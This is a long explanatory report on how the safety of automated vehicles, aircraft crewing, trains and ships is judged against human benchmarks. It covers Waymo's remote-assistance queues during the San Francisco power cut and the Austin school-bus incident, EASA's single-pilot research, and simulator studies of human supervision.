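Moving to a new city raises the same question. Insurers often handle it with credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies to driverless fleets. In its usual form, the estimate is

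Z × new rate + (1 − Z) × old rate, where Z = E ÷ (E + K)

Here E is the distance driven in the new place, and K is larger when the analyst expects the two places to be more alike. If E is 2 million miles and K is 10 million, Z is one sixth. A rate of 3 in the new city and 1.3 in the old ones then gives an estimate of about 1.6. This estimate is reasonable for setting a premium, but a regulator may prefer to wait, because a good record elsewhere can hide a local problem when K is large.

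### The safety case

Before launch, a company has to argue in its safety case that the car will be safe enough. It divides its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Waymo's main claim is that its service has an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo lists possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them, and evaluates the vehicle's design, its driving and the way the service operates.

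One branch of a safety argument for a self-driving car might claim that the car will not hit people who cross a road away from a crossing. This requires the sensors to detect a person in the dark, the software to track where the person is going, and the car to brake early enough. Tests with dummies could support the claim about sensors, and simulations could cover many walking speeds. An independent reviewer of Uber's system could have asked for evidence about tracking and might have found the flaw in it before the crash in Tempe.

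Reconstructed crashes can provide some evidence about deaths before a fleet has driven far enough to measure its death rate. In simulations of fatal crashes reconstructed from Chandler, Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, though it depends on Waymo's own simulator.

A company can write a persuasive safety case for an unsafe car, because the case covers only the hazards the company has thought of. The case is easier to test if it includes predictions, such as a maximum rate of injury crashes in the first 5 million miles. If the fleet exceeds that rate, some part of the argument is wrong, even if the fleet is still safer than human drivers.

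### Watching for harm after launch

Monitoring has to relate incidents to exposure, and both have to cover the same fleet. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found no clear trend in incidents involving automated vehicles, either in total or per million miles. The paper warns against concluding that its average of 1.67 incidents per million miles is close to the human crash rate, though the figures look similar. The incidents come from several states and include near misses, while the miles come only from California.

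American federal data still don't allow routine monitoring. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) could not give a crash rate for any company except Waymo. Since June 2025, the regulator has set damage thresholds for reporting that are closer to those for human drivers, which reduces trivial reports. Teoh and colleagues also want companies to report mileage by month, place and mode of operation, and want the regulator to ban companies from redacting whole descriptions. With those changes, researchers could update the comparison without reading hundreds of reports by hand.

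Crash counts would still leave out some harms. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports safety advocates' objection that Waymo's data are incomplete, and describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026. Crash databases do not record harm to a patient who reaches hospital late. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as a cyclist falling while swerving around it, because police data omit them for human drivers too. This keeps the comparison fair, but causing many such falls would not worsen a fleet's results.

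For every million miles driven, a city could count how often driverless cars delay emergency vehicles, how many minutes the delays last, and how long the company takes to move the cars. A benchmark for human drivers would be hard to build, because nobody records how often they get in an ambulance's way. The city could still set a limit and require the company to meet it.

Texas requires companies to get state authorisation before they operate commercial driverless vehicles, and to have a plan that tells emergency crews how to deal with the vehicles. These rules come from Senate Bill 2807, which passed in 2025 and has applied to operators since 2026. The state can suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public, without waiting for a crash rate to become statistically significant.

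Federal investigators can also examine a single event. In 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The crash is one of fewer than 200 injury crashes in Waymo's statistics, but investigators can ask whether a careful driver, seeing children near a school, would already have slowed down.

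## Remote supervision of many machines

When a company removes the last person from its cars, it keeps staff in an office to help the cars remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compares their work to that of a dispatcher advising a human driver. One helper may serve dozens of vehicles, so safety depends on how good the helpers' answers are and on whether a helper is free when many vehicles need help at once.

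### One request from start to finish

Suppose a driverless car reaches a junction where the traffic lights have gone dark. Its software determines with fairly high confidence that the car should treat the junction as a four-way stop, but requests confirmation from a person. The delays in the table come mainly from Waymo's reply to Senator Markey, one of the seven he received.

| Step | What happens | Delay |
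|---|---|---|
| Doubt | The car slows or stops and sends a question with camera images | Not disclosed |
| Transmission | The question reaches a remote centre | About 0.15 seconds to the United States, 0.25 to the Philippines |
| Queue | Software looks for a free helper who has trained for this type of question | Usually short, but many minutes in a surge |
| Answer | The helper studies the scene and replies | Probably most of the total, which averages "a matter of seconds" |
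| Return | The answer reaches the car | 0.15 or 0.25 seconds again |
| Check | The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows or rejects it | Not disclosed |

Using a helper in the Philippines adds about 0.2 seconds to the signal's round trip, which is little compared with the time a person needs to understand the scene. The companies say that the car keeps steering and braking for itself while it waits. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that every millisecond counts when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation, which would be true if the car relied on the helper to avoid a collision.

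A bigger risk is that the scene changes while the helper is looking at it. If the exchange takes 8 seconds, a cyclist riding at 18 km/h has moved 40 metres by the time the answer arrives. The car therefore has to check the advice against the current scene. In an example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Transmission delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance, because the remote driver sees the road late and the car receives each command late. Even if the driver reacts instantly, a car at 50 km/h travels 4 metres before it can respond when the delay is 0.15 seconds each way, and 7 metres when it is 0.25 seconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 0.3-second delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no comparable limit for remote assistance.

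Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its vehicles. They may take control only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, the car travels 1.3 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. The cap removes much of the danger from delay, but a remote driver can still miss something the cameras show poorly. Tesla has reported two crashes with a remote operator driving.

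Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a similar tool that lets a specially trained helper prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. As of February, staff had used the tool only in training.

### What the companies disclosed

The next table combines information from the seven letters with figures that some companies later gave Markey's office. The delays are not strictly comparable because some are medians or typical values and others are worst cases.

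| Company | Where the helpers work | One-way delay in milliseconds | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140, at worst 500 | 7¾ hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the helper, 80 back | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | 7½ hours of active work |
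| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 from the United States, 250 from abroad | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | United States, several centres | At worst 333 | Not given |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The whole workforce is larger, since keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, the work of roughly 300 people with 40-hour weeks. Fewer than 70 are available for any one question, because helpers may answer only the types of question they have passed a test on.

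About half of Waymo's helpers are in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Markey's office objects that they have not shown they know American traffic rules. Waymo says it trains them in the rules where its cars drive and has a team in the United States handle the most complex tasks, such as dealing with the police after a collision. Waymo could help settle the argument by publishing the share of each site's answers that are wrong.

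In its letter, Waymo treats the ratio of helpers to vehicles as confidential, although anyone can calculate it from two numbers the company has published. It would be more useful to know how often the cars send requests for help, but none of the seven companies would disclose this.

### Why the average ratio says little

An assumed rate shows how the queue works. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and each question takes a helper one minute. The average number of busy helpers is

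requests per minute × minutes per request = 50 × 1 = 50

With 70 people on duty, 20 are free on average. This is a comfortable margin if the cars request help independently of each other. In that case, the standard formula for call centres, Erlang C, gives a chance of about 1 in 200 that a request has to wait at all.

Now suppose something makes every car request help three times as often. Each minute, 150 requests arrive and the helpers answer 70, so the backlog grows by 80 a minute. After ten minutes, up to 800 cars are waiting, and the last in the queue will wait about 11 minutes for an answer.

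Waiting cars send no new requests, so the backlog eventually levels off when the cars still driving send only 70 requests a minute in total. At three requests an hour each, that is 1,400 cars. If the other 1,600 can't solve their problems without help, more than half the fleet is standing still at any moment, and each request takes about 23 minutes to resolve.

These results depend heavily on how long each question takes to answer. If it took ten seconds instead of a minute, the same 70 people could answer 420 requests a minute and would easily cope with the surge. Waymo says a typical exchange lasts seconds, so its real margin may be much larger than in the example. But the ratio is one helper to 43 cars whether most of the staff are idle or half the fleet has stopped. The average staffing ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether a centre can cope when many cars meet the same problem at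 once.

Hiring enough people for the worst surge in requests for help would be expensive, since most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. A company can also program its cars to request help less often, or take cars off the road before the queue grows too long.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. The timeline draws on two filings with California's Public Utilities Commission, one from Waymo (2026) and the other from the city's transport agency, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

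| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic. They have to move it so that more crews can get through. |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests to Waymo's helpers rise well above the usual number. |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance. A stalled Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
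| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a street near a fire. Ten minutes later, one of them is still on hold. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives most of its reports about stalled cars. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both report this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as were there. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

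SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was much higher, because its staff were too busy to record everything. It also says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes.

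Waymo's cars can cross junctions unaided when the traffic signals are out, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports more than 7,000 such crossings on the day of the power cut. But in some cases a car requested confirmation and waited until a helper replied. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Two months after the power cut, it told Markey that helpers only give advice and that its cars usually resolve their own queries. Both accounts can be true, but a car waiting in a junction can't move out of the way until a helper replies, even if it doesn't need help to avoid a crash.

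The queue can't explain all of the disruption, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before requests surged. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the wider disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline partly supports him, because Waymo kept the service running for almost an hour after the surge began. But the cars were also designed to wait for an answer.

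Stalled cars also blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. If helpers answer requests in the order they arrive, they may tell a car to proceed while the one in front of it is still waiting for an answer. The queue therefore has to account for where the cars are.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. Its staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask fewer questions. This is a sensible remedy for dark signals, but it won't help with a surge with another cause, such as an earthquake that blocks streets across the city. At a hearing in March, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. KQED also reports that a 2024 state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide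 a telephone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as fleets grow. The arithmetic of the queue supports this, because a company that triples both its fleet and its remote staff has the same waiting times in a surge but three times as many cars stopped in the streets.

### The school bus in Austin

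A helper who answers promptly can still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

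Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, and a helper in Novi, Michigan, answered no. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash.

The car was driving legally until it received the answer. Markey's office treats the event as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice, and the objection is strong for questions of fact. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But if it requests help because its software can't identify an object, it has little basis for overruling the reply.

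Markey's office also asked whether the helper lacked an American driving licence, or whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither seems likely, because the helper worked in Michigan and the stop arms were out from before the question was asked until after the car had moved off. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so the reason for the wrong answer is still unknown.

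Remote help explains at most part of Waymo's difficulty with school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that by the time Waymo recalled its cars in December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. The January event happened after that recall, which was a software update for 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB is also investigating a passing on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

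### Tests for a remote centre

The two cases expose different weaknesses, so a centre needs more than one test. Cosmin-Spanoche finds points worth testing by listing the tasks of an automated lorry, its safety driver and its operations centre side by side and looking for places where one depends on another. Researchers first used this kind of analysis for autonomous ships with remote operators. The pass marks below are invented examples.

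| Test | How to run it | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Time every request from the moment the car sends it | 99% within 20 seconds over the year, and within 60 seconds in the worst hour |
| Accuracy | Mix recorded scenes with known answers into the ordinary work | No dangerous error in 3,000 answers to each type of question |
| Peak load | Simulate a power cut across a city while one centre is closed | No car waits in a junction for more than two minutes |
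| Lost connection | Cut the link to one car during a request, then to every car in a district | Every car reaches a safe state without blocking an emergency route |
| Shift length | Compare speed and accuracy in the first and last hours, by day and by night | No meaningful rise in errors |

Companies should report response times as percentiles because an average can hide the slow responses that matter most. If helpers answer 990 requests in 5 seconds each and 10 in ten minutes each, the average is 11 seconds, which a company could fairly call "a matter of seconds". Percentiles calculated over a whole year can still hide a disaster, because 0.1% of a year is almost nine hours, longer than San Francisco's worst evening. The company should therefore report its worst hour as well.

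Accuracy is easier to measure among remote helpers than among drivers who supervise a single car. Answering a planted question is part of a helper's normal work, so it doesn't put them on guard for the next one. Showing that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong takes about 3,000 independent answers without an error, but the fleet generates that many questions in an hour at the assumed rate of 50 requests a minute. Testers should count the two kinds of error separately, because a helper who wrongly says there is no active school bus may endanger a child, while a false report of one only delays the car.

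Waymo already measures its helpers' accuracy and speed, and Tesla audits a random selection of requests, but neither published an error rate in its letter. Waymo also had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its programme in 2025. Waymo says the audit covered training, procedures and whether the work counted as remote assistance rather than remote driving. The audit is useful evidence of how the centre prepares its staff, but not of how they perform when requests surge.

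The peak-load test should include the closure of a support centre, because a fire or power cut could affect the staff as well as the cars. Waymo can move work automatically between its four sites. If the 70 helpers were split evenly between them, losing one site would leave about 52 people to do work that, in the example, keeps 50 busy on an ordinary day. Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are and reduces the number of robotaxis in service if necessary. A tester could check whether such a rule takes effect before the queue grows, since cars already on the road still need somewhere to stop.

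Waymo, Motional and Nuro say that a car that loses its connection will bring itself to a safe state. One car can usually find a place to pull over, but a mobile network failure could send hundreds of cars looking for places at once. Remote driving also needs a test in which the link fails while the car is moving under a person's control. Tesla's cars check the connection before they accept commands, but its letter leaves out what they do if the link then fails.

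There is little evidence on how long a helper's shift should be. Aurora's 12-hour shift seems long when May Mobility gives its helpers frequent breaks, but helpers who answer occasional questions may tire more slowly than those who answer them without a pause. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is for people watching a quiet display for faults, whereas most helpers respond to requests. Aurora could plant the same test scenes in the first and eleventh hours, and shorten the shift if its staff make more mistakes in the eleventh.

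## Pilots, train drivers and ships' officers

A robotaxi waiting for an answer can stand still, even if it blocks the street. An airliner cannot stop in the air, a fast train needs kilometres to stop, and a ship that stops may drift ashore. Pilots, train drivers and ships' officers also set a higher human benchmark than most motorists.

### One pilot awake in the cruise

European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet, and on very long flights airlines add a third or fourth so that they can take turns sleeping. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a cheaper arrangement, called extended minimum-crew operations, that would need fewer pilots on long flights. During the cruise, one pilot would fly alone with the autopilot on while the other slept. Both would be at the controls for the rest of the flight. A later step would be to have a single pilot for the whole flight.

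The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether the first arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines literature reviews, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The researchers asked what would replace the missing pilot in each of about 25 situations, from a radio call to an engine failure. They did not compare accident rates.

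In a normal crew, one pilot flies while the other monitors and usually handles the radio. A lone pilot does all of this, which is manageable in a quiet cruise. If the work becomes too much or a difficult decision comes up, the lone pilot is supposed to wake the resting colleague. This plan works best for problems that develop slowly. In the A350 simulator experiment, pilots who called their colleague early in a passenger's medical emergency had a lighter workload than those who waited.

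The plan is weaker when the autopilot is part of the problem. If the aircraft departs from its set speed, the autopilot has disconnected, has the wrong setting or has failed. The lone pilot must then correct the speed and work out the cause, perhaps with several alarms sounding, before anyone can help. Boeing made mistaken assumptions about how crews would respond in the 737 MAX, which is a reason to test such combinations rather than assume a trained pilot will cope.

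A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds afterwards. The manufacturers' aircraft would probably start an emergency descent automatically, but the sleeping pilot would still have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask, possibly within 15 seconds. Rutten and colleagues were unsure whether this is feasible.

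A working autopilot can hold the aircraft steady for hours, which gives the crew time, but the flight is safe only once it has landed. The researchers therefore want crews to choose possible diversion airports before departure and discuss them again before one pilot goes to sleep.

### Waking the second pilot

People think poorly for a while after waking, a state called sleep inertia. Studies reviewed for the project suggest that it can last up to 35 minutes. Current European guidance already lets one pilot on a two-pilot flight nap for up to 45 minutes, after which the pilot should have 20 minutes to recover before taking control. Under the new proposal, a rest period would last up to 150 minutes, including the time to wake up, recover and hear what has happened.

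Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"*, tested this with five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m. At 6:30 a.m. the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit, wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity, while the captain flew alone.

| | Rest cut short (three crews) | Rest completed (two crews) |
|---|---|---|
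| Rest begins | 6:30 | 6:30 |
| Rest ends | 7:37, when the destination airport closes | 9:00, as planned |
| Engine fire | 7:40, three minutes after the rest ends | 9:40, forty minutes after the rest ends |

The crews with a newly woken first officer dealt with the fire about as fast as the others. But one of the three first officers did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both jobs. He succeeded but reported that it took more effort.

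This is weak evidence that sleep inertia does no harm. Even counting all three interrupted crews as successes, the true failure rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The researchers had planned for ten crews, each tested in both conditions, but had trouble recruiting pilots. The airport closure also woke the first officers before the fire broke out, giving them more time to wake up fully than if the fire itself had woken them.

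The experiment was more informative about the pilot who stayed awake. Captains felt more tired and bored while flying alone than before or after. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the rest period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start must have contributed, but long-haul pilots often work at night too.

A second experiment used harder problems, but the pilots did not sleep. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests of airline crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich over nine days in September 2024. This time the first officer flew alone while the captain waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar. In one scenario, a passenger became steadily more ill on the way to Buenos Aires. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. About two minutes after the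 first officer called for help, a researcher brought the captain back.

The captains then had to pretend to be half asleep, and for 15 minutes they were not allowed to touch anything or take part in decisions. Most participants found this rule hard to follow, and several thought it would never work on a real flight, especially when the captain was the one who had to keep quiet. The captains were wide awake, so their impatience may overstate the problem. But a fixed waiting time is little use if crews ignore it in an emergency, and letting pilots decide for themselves when they are ready is risky because people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

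The hydraulic failures gave some of the lone pilots a heavy workload, although the workload varied widely between crews. The researchers concluded that a pilot could complete the recovery alone only if the autopilot still worked. Neither experiment combined a complicated failure with a colleague who had really been asleep, which is the situation that matters most for the proposal.

### What the other pilot notices

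A second pilot catches mistakes that the first has not noticed. In the A350 experiment, one pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport for the sick passenger. The crew corrected the choice only after the captain returned and they went through the options together. One such error among a few crews isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Software could check some predictable tasks, such as entering a value, but Rutten and colleagues found no system or procedure that could replace a second pilot's judgement on a decision like the choice of airport.

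The second pilot also notices when the first stops functioning. In a 1971 simulator study by Harper and colleagues, pilots took an average of 90 seconds, with a range of 30 seconds to 4 minutes, to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues treat this as the standard for a monitoring system and doubt that any existing device meets it.

Each of the alternatives has a gap:

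- Cameras can measure how often and how long the eyes close, but sunglasses or poor light may defeat them.
- Electrodes on the head or chest measure more, but pilots are unlikely to accept them.
- Software that looks for illogical inputs has nothing to look at during a long cruise, when the pilot may not need to touch anything.
- A button that the pilot must press at intervals, like the vigilance device in a train, could give false alarms or interrupt other work.
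- Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a cargo flight has none.

If a pilot collapses at a random moment between two cabin checks, the average wait for the next check is 7.5 minutes, five times as long as the colleague in the next seat took to notice. A flight attendant might also fail to notice that a pilot who is awake is confused.

Pilots in the project's survey mentioned fatigue more often than any other impairment, and many had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. Fatigue weakens the two-pilot benchmark as well as the proposal, because both pilots are not always alert. A fair comparison would use how alert real crews are in the fifth hour of a night flight. It would also count any benefit from the extra sleep, since a pilot who has rested for two hours may land the aircraft better. The researchers could not say whether the new arrangement would leave pilots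 better rested overall.

Toilet breaks are also an obstacle. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in while the other pilot rests for up to 150 minutes, but healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours on average. A pilot who can't wait would have to leave the controls to someone who has just woken up.

### The regulator's decision and the replies

EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This means that the evidence was insufficient, not that the research showed the arrangement to be dangerous. Some evidence was missing because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of systems under development, including those for monitoring the pilot and briefing the one who returns. Those systems may be better than the researchers could assume. But the manufacturers want the rules changed, so it is reasonable to expect them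 to supply the proof.

The case for moving quickly is also weaker than for robotaxis. If a driverless car is safer than the people it replaces, delaying it means more people die. Flying with one pilot awake is meant to reduce the number of pilots needed, and the researchers did not expect airlines to save money unless regulators also relaxed the limits on working hours.

The manufacturers had already had a setback in January, when Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had moved its target from 2027 to 2030. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the outcome in June was no surprise, because EASA had said in its January plan that cockpits would have to change first.

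Pilots' unions welcomed the result. According to the British magazine FLYER, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, said the idea had stalled for the time being. The pilots' statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* adds that this is "not a final verdict" and warns against compromising safety for commercial convenience. Before the results were in, the European Cockpit Association's *The Human and the Concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations* had already argued that cockpit automation was not mature enough for one pilot. The researchers' findings support the unions on this point, although unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft.

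Manufacturers argue that advanced systems, new procedures and training can together make up for the missing pilot. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research. It also linked the pause to union opposition, whereas EASA bases its own explanation on the study.

EASA now wants manufacturers to introduce a "smart cockpit" while two pilots are still at the controls. The technology would monitor alertness, reduce workload and detect incapacitation, and regulators would consider smaller crews only after it had proved beneficial in normal flights. This order is sensible because an alertness monitor that misses a dozing pilot does much less harm when a colleague is in the next seat, and investigators can check the monitor against the colleague's account.

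### The locomotive simulator

Automation on trains ranges from systems that hold a set speed to trains that run with nobody on board. In the 1990s, Lanzilotta and Sheridan tested how the level of automation affects a driver's ability to notice faults. They ran the experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the Volpe Center, a US federal transport research centre, and describe it in *Human Factors Phase III* (2005).

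Twelve students each drove a simulated high-speed train for three sessions of three hours, on a 50-kilometre line between two stations. In one session they controlled the speed by hand. In another they had partial automation, which held a speed they chose and could stop the train precisely at a station. In the third, an autopilot controlled the speed and stopped at the stations while the students watched for trouble. The order of the sessions varied between students, so practice should not favour any level of automation.

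The researchers introduced three kinds of failure. In a brake failure, the pressure on a gauge fell slowly until the student switched to another compressor. In a motor failure, one of four current meters dropped to zero, and the student had to cut the power before resetting a circuit breaker. In the third, a car got stuck on a level crossing and the student had to brake. The table gives the average response time in seconds, with the longest in brackets.

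| Failure | Manual control | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | 22.8 (61.9) | 32.7 (119.2) | 22.0 (78.1) |
| Motor failure | 11.4 (78.7) | 20.1 (122.6) | 12.7 (38.6) |
| Car on the crossing | 4.1 (14.8) | 4.1 (14.8) | 5.1 (17.4) |

On average, the students took longest to respond to both faults on the instrument panel with partial automation, and responded about as quickly with full automation as under manual control. Lanzilotta and Sheridan explain this by where the students had to look. Under manual control they checked the panel constantly to keep the right speed. With partial automation they no longer needed to, but they still had to watch the line to know where to change the setting. With full automation, most of their remaining work was looking for faults.

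The explanation is plausible, but one result does not fit it well. If it were right, students who spent more time looking out of the window should have noticed the stuck car sooner, but they did not. The researchers suggest that everyone paid attention at the crossings because these were few, in known places and obviously dangerous.

The differences in the averages may also be due to chance. Each figure comes from 24 responses, an average of two per student. For brake failures, responses averaged 9.9 seconds slower with partial automation than with manual control, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 seconds faster to 24 seconds slower, even if all the responses are independent. The spread of the times did differ significantly, and was about twice as wide with partial automation as with manual control. The spread matters for safety because the slowest responses are the dangerous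 ones. However, response times usually include a few extreme values, which can easily distort the statistical test that the researchers used.

The figures are not a safe guide to how real train drivers would perform. The students had six hours of training and earned bonuses for good responses. Each of them met 18 failures in nine hours, an average of one every half hour, which gave them good reason to keep looking. A professional may go months without a serious fault, and has probably learned to recognise one by sound or feel, which a desk with two screens cannot reproduce. The automation itself never failed, so the experiment tested whether people notice a broken train while a machine is driving, but not whether they would notice the machine driving too fast.

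Nine of the 12 students felt least aware of the situation under full automation, yet six liked it best. Operators' preferences are therefore a poor guide to how well an arrangement keeps them informed.

### Obstacles on an open line

A driverless train on an ordinary line would have to do what the driver does when a car, a tree or a person is on the track. The obvious human benchmark is how far ahead drivers detect these obstacles and how often they miss them. How much detection helps safety depends on the train's stopping distance. The next table assumes that the driver responds after 4 seconds, about as fast as the students at the crossing, and that the train brakes at 1 metre per second squared.

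| Speed | Distance covered before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 44 m | about 110 m |
| 100 km/h | 111 m | about 500 m |
| 160 km/h | 178 m | about 1,170 m |
| 300 km/h | 333 m | about 3,800 m |

A driver who is paying attention can often stop in time at 40 km/h, but at 300 km/h nobody can see far enough ahead to do so. Railways therefore depend on keeping obstacles off fast lines and on signals that keep trains apart, and rely on the driver's eyesight only as a last defence.

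Suppose a train driver travelling at 160 km/h sees a car on the track 400 metres ahead and brakes after 4 seconds. The train hits the car at about 141 km/h. A machine that detects the car at the same distance and brakes after half a second hits it at about 126 km/h. Although the machine responds eight times as fast, the people in the car are probably no better off. To avoid the collision, the machine would have to detect the car from about a kilometre away.

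A test of detection should therefore measure distance first and reaction time second. Researchers could place dummies and old cars beside a test track and record how far away drivers and sensors first detect them, by day, at night and in fog. They would also have to count false alarms, because a train that brakes hard for a plastic bag can injure standing passengers. The drivers should not know that obstacles are coming, or they will look harder than they do at work and the benchmark will be too high.

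Drivers also do more than detect obstacles. In the example, the train reaches a person on the track about 9 seconds after the driver first sees them, which is enough time for the person to move if the driver sounds the horn at once. After a collision, the driver can warn other trains and help passengers. A driverless train that detects obstacles as well as a driver but does none of this would be less safe than the train it replaced.

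On a closed metro line, tunnels, fences and platform-edge doors keep people and vehicles off the track, and there are no level crossings. The trains are alike, run at moderate speed and are seldom far from a station. The barriers allow the railway to be safe even if its trains cannot detect obstacles ahead, so a good safety record there is no evidence that a train could detect a cow on a country line.

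Stopping is a better safe state for a train than for a car, because the signals hold back the train behind. In some cases, such as a fire in a tunnel, the train should normally continue to a place where people can get out. A long stop can also become dangerous if passengers lose patience and climb down onto the track. Somebody on board or in a control room has to recognise these cases.

### Supervising a ship that steers itself

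Autonomous ships use radar, cameras and position signals to detect other vessels, and software to plan a route around them. A person may watch from the bridge or from a shore centre, possibly with several ships to look after. Events at sea usually unfold more slowly than on a road. Two ships four nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 15 knots each, meet in eight minutes. But a large ship turns and stops slowly, so a decision to avoid a collision must be made well before then.

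A simulator experiment in Norway tested what officers do with that time. Seven deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship in eight encounters based on real traffic in a fjord. An alert called them to the bridge after each encounter had begun, and a chart showed the ship's planned manoeuvre. They had one to two minutes to understand the traffic and decide whether to take over before the manoeuvre began. Each officer had only one ship, but an operator ashore would face much the same task after turning from another vessel.

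Independent experts had judged in advance that the ship's plan was acceptable in half of the encounters and that the officer should intervene in the other half. The researchers could therefore count the errors that officers missed, which most intervention logs leave out.

The officers did well in simple traffic and worse in complicated traffic, and they differed widely in how often they intervened. One intervened in seven of the eight encounters, catching all four bad plans but also overriding three of the four good ones. Another intervened only twice and so must have let at least two bad plans go ahead. The ship's plans were the same for both, so the difference came entirely from the officers.

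In one encounter where the experts saw no need to act, five of the seven officers took over, and two of them brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel. In interviews afterwards, those two were unaware of this and thought they had handled the situation well. In other cases, officers intervened needlessly because they agreed with the ship's plan but wanted to carry it out sooner, which a button for approving the plan early would have allowed.

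Officers who said they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than those who did not. There were only seven people, so anything short of a strong relationship could have been missed. Even so, relying on operators to report when they do not understand the system would be risky.

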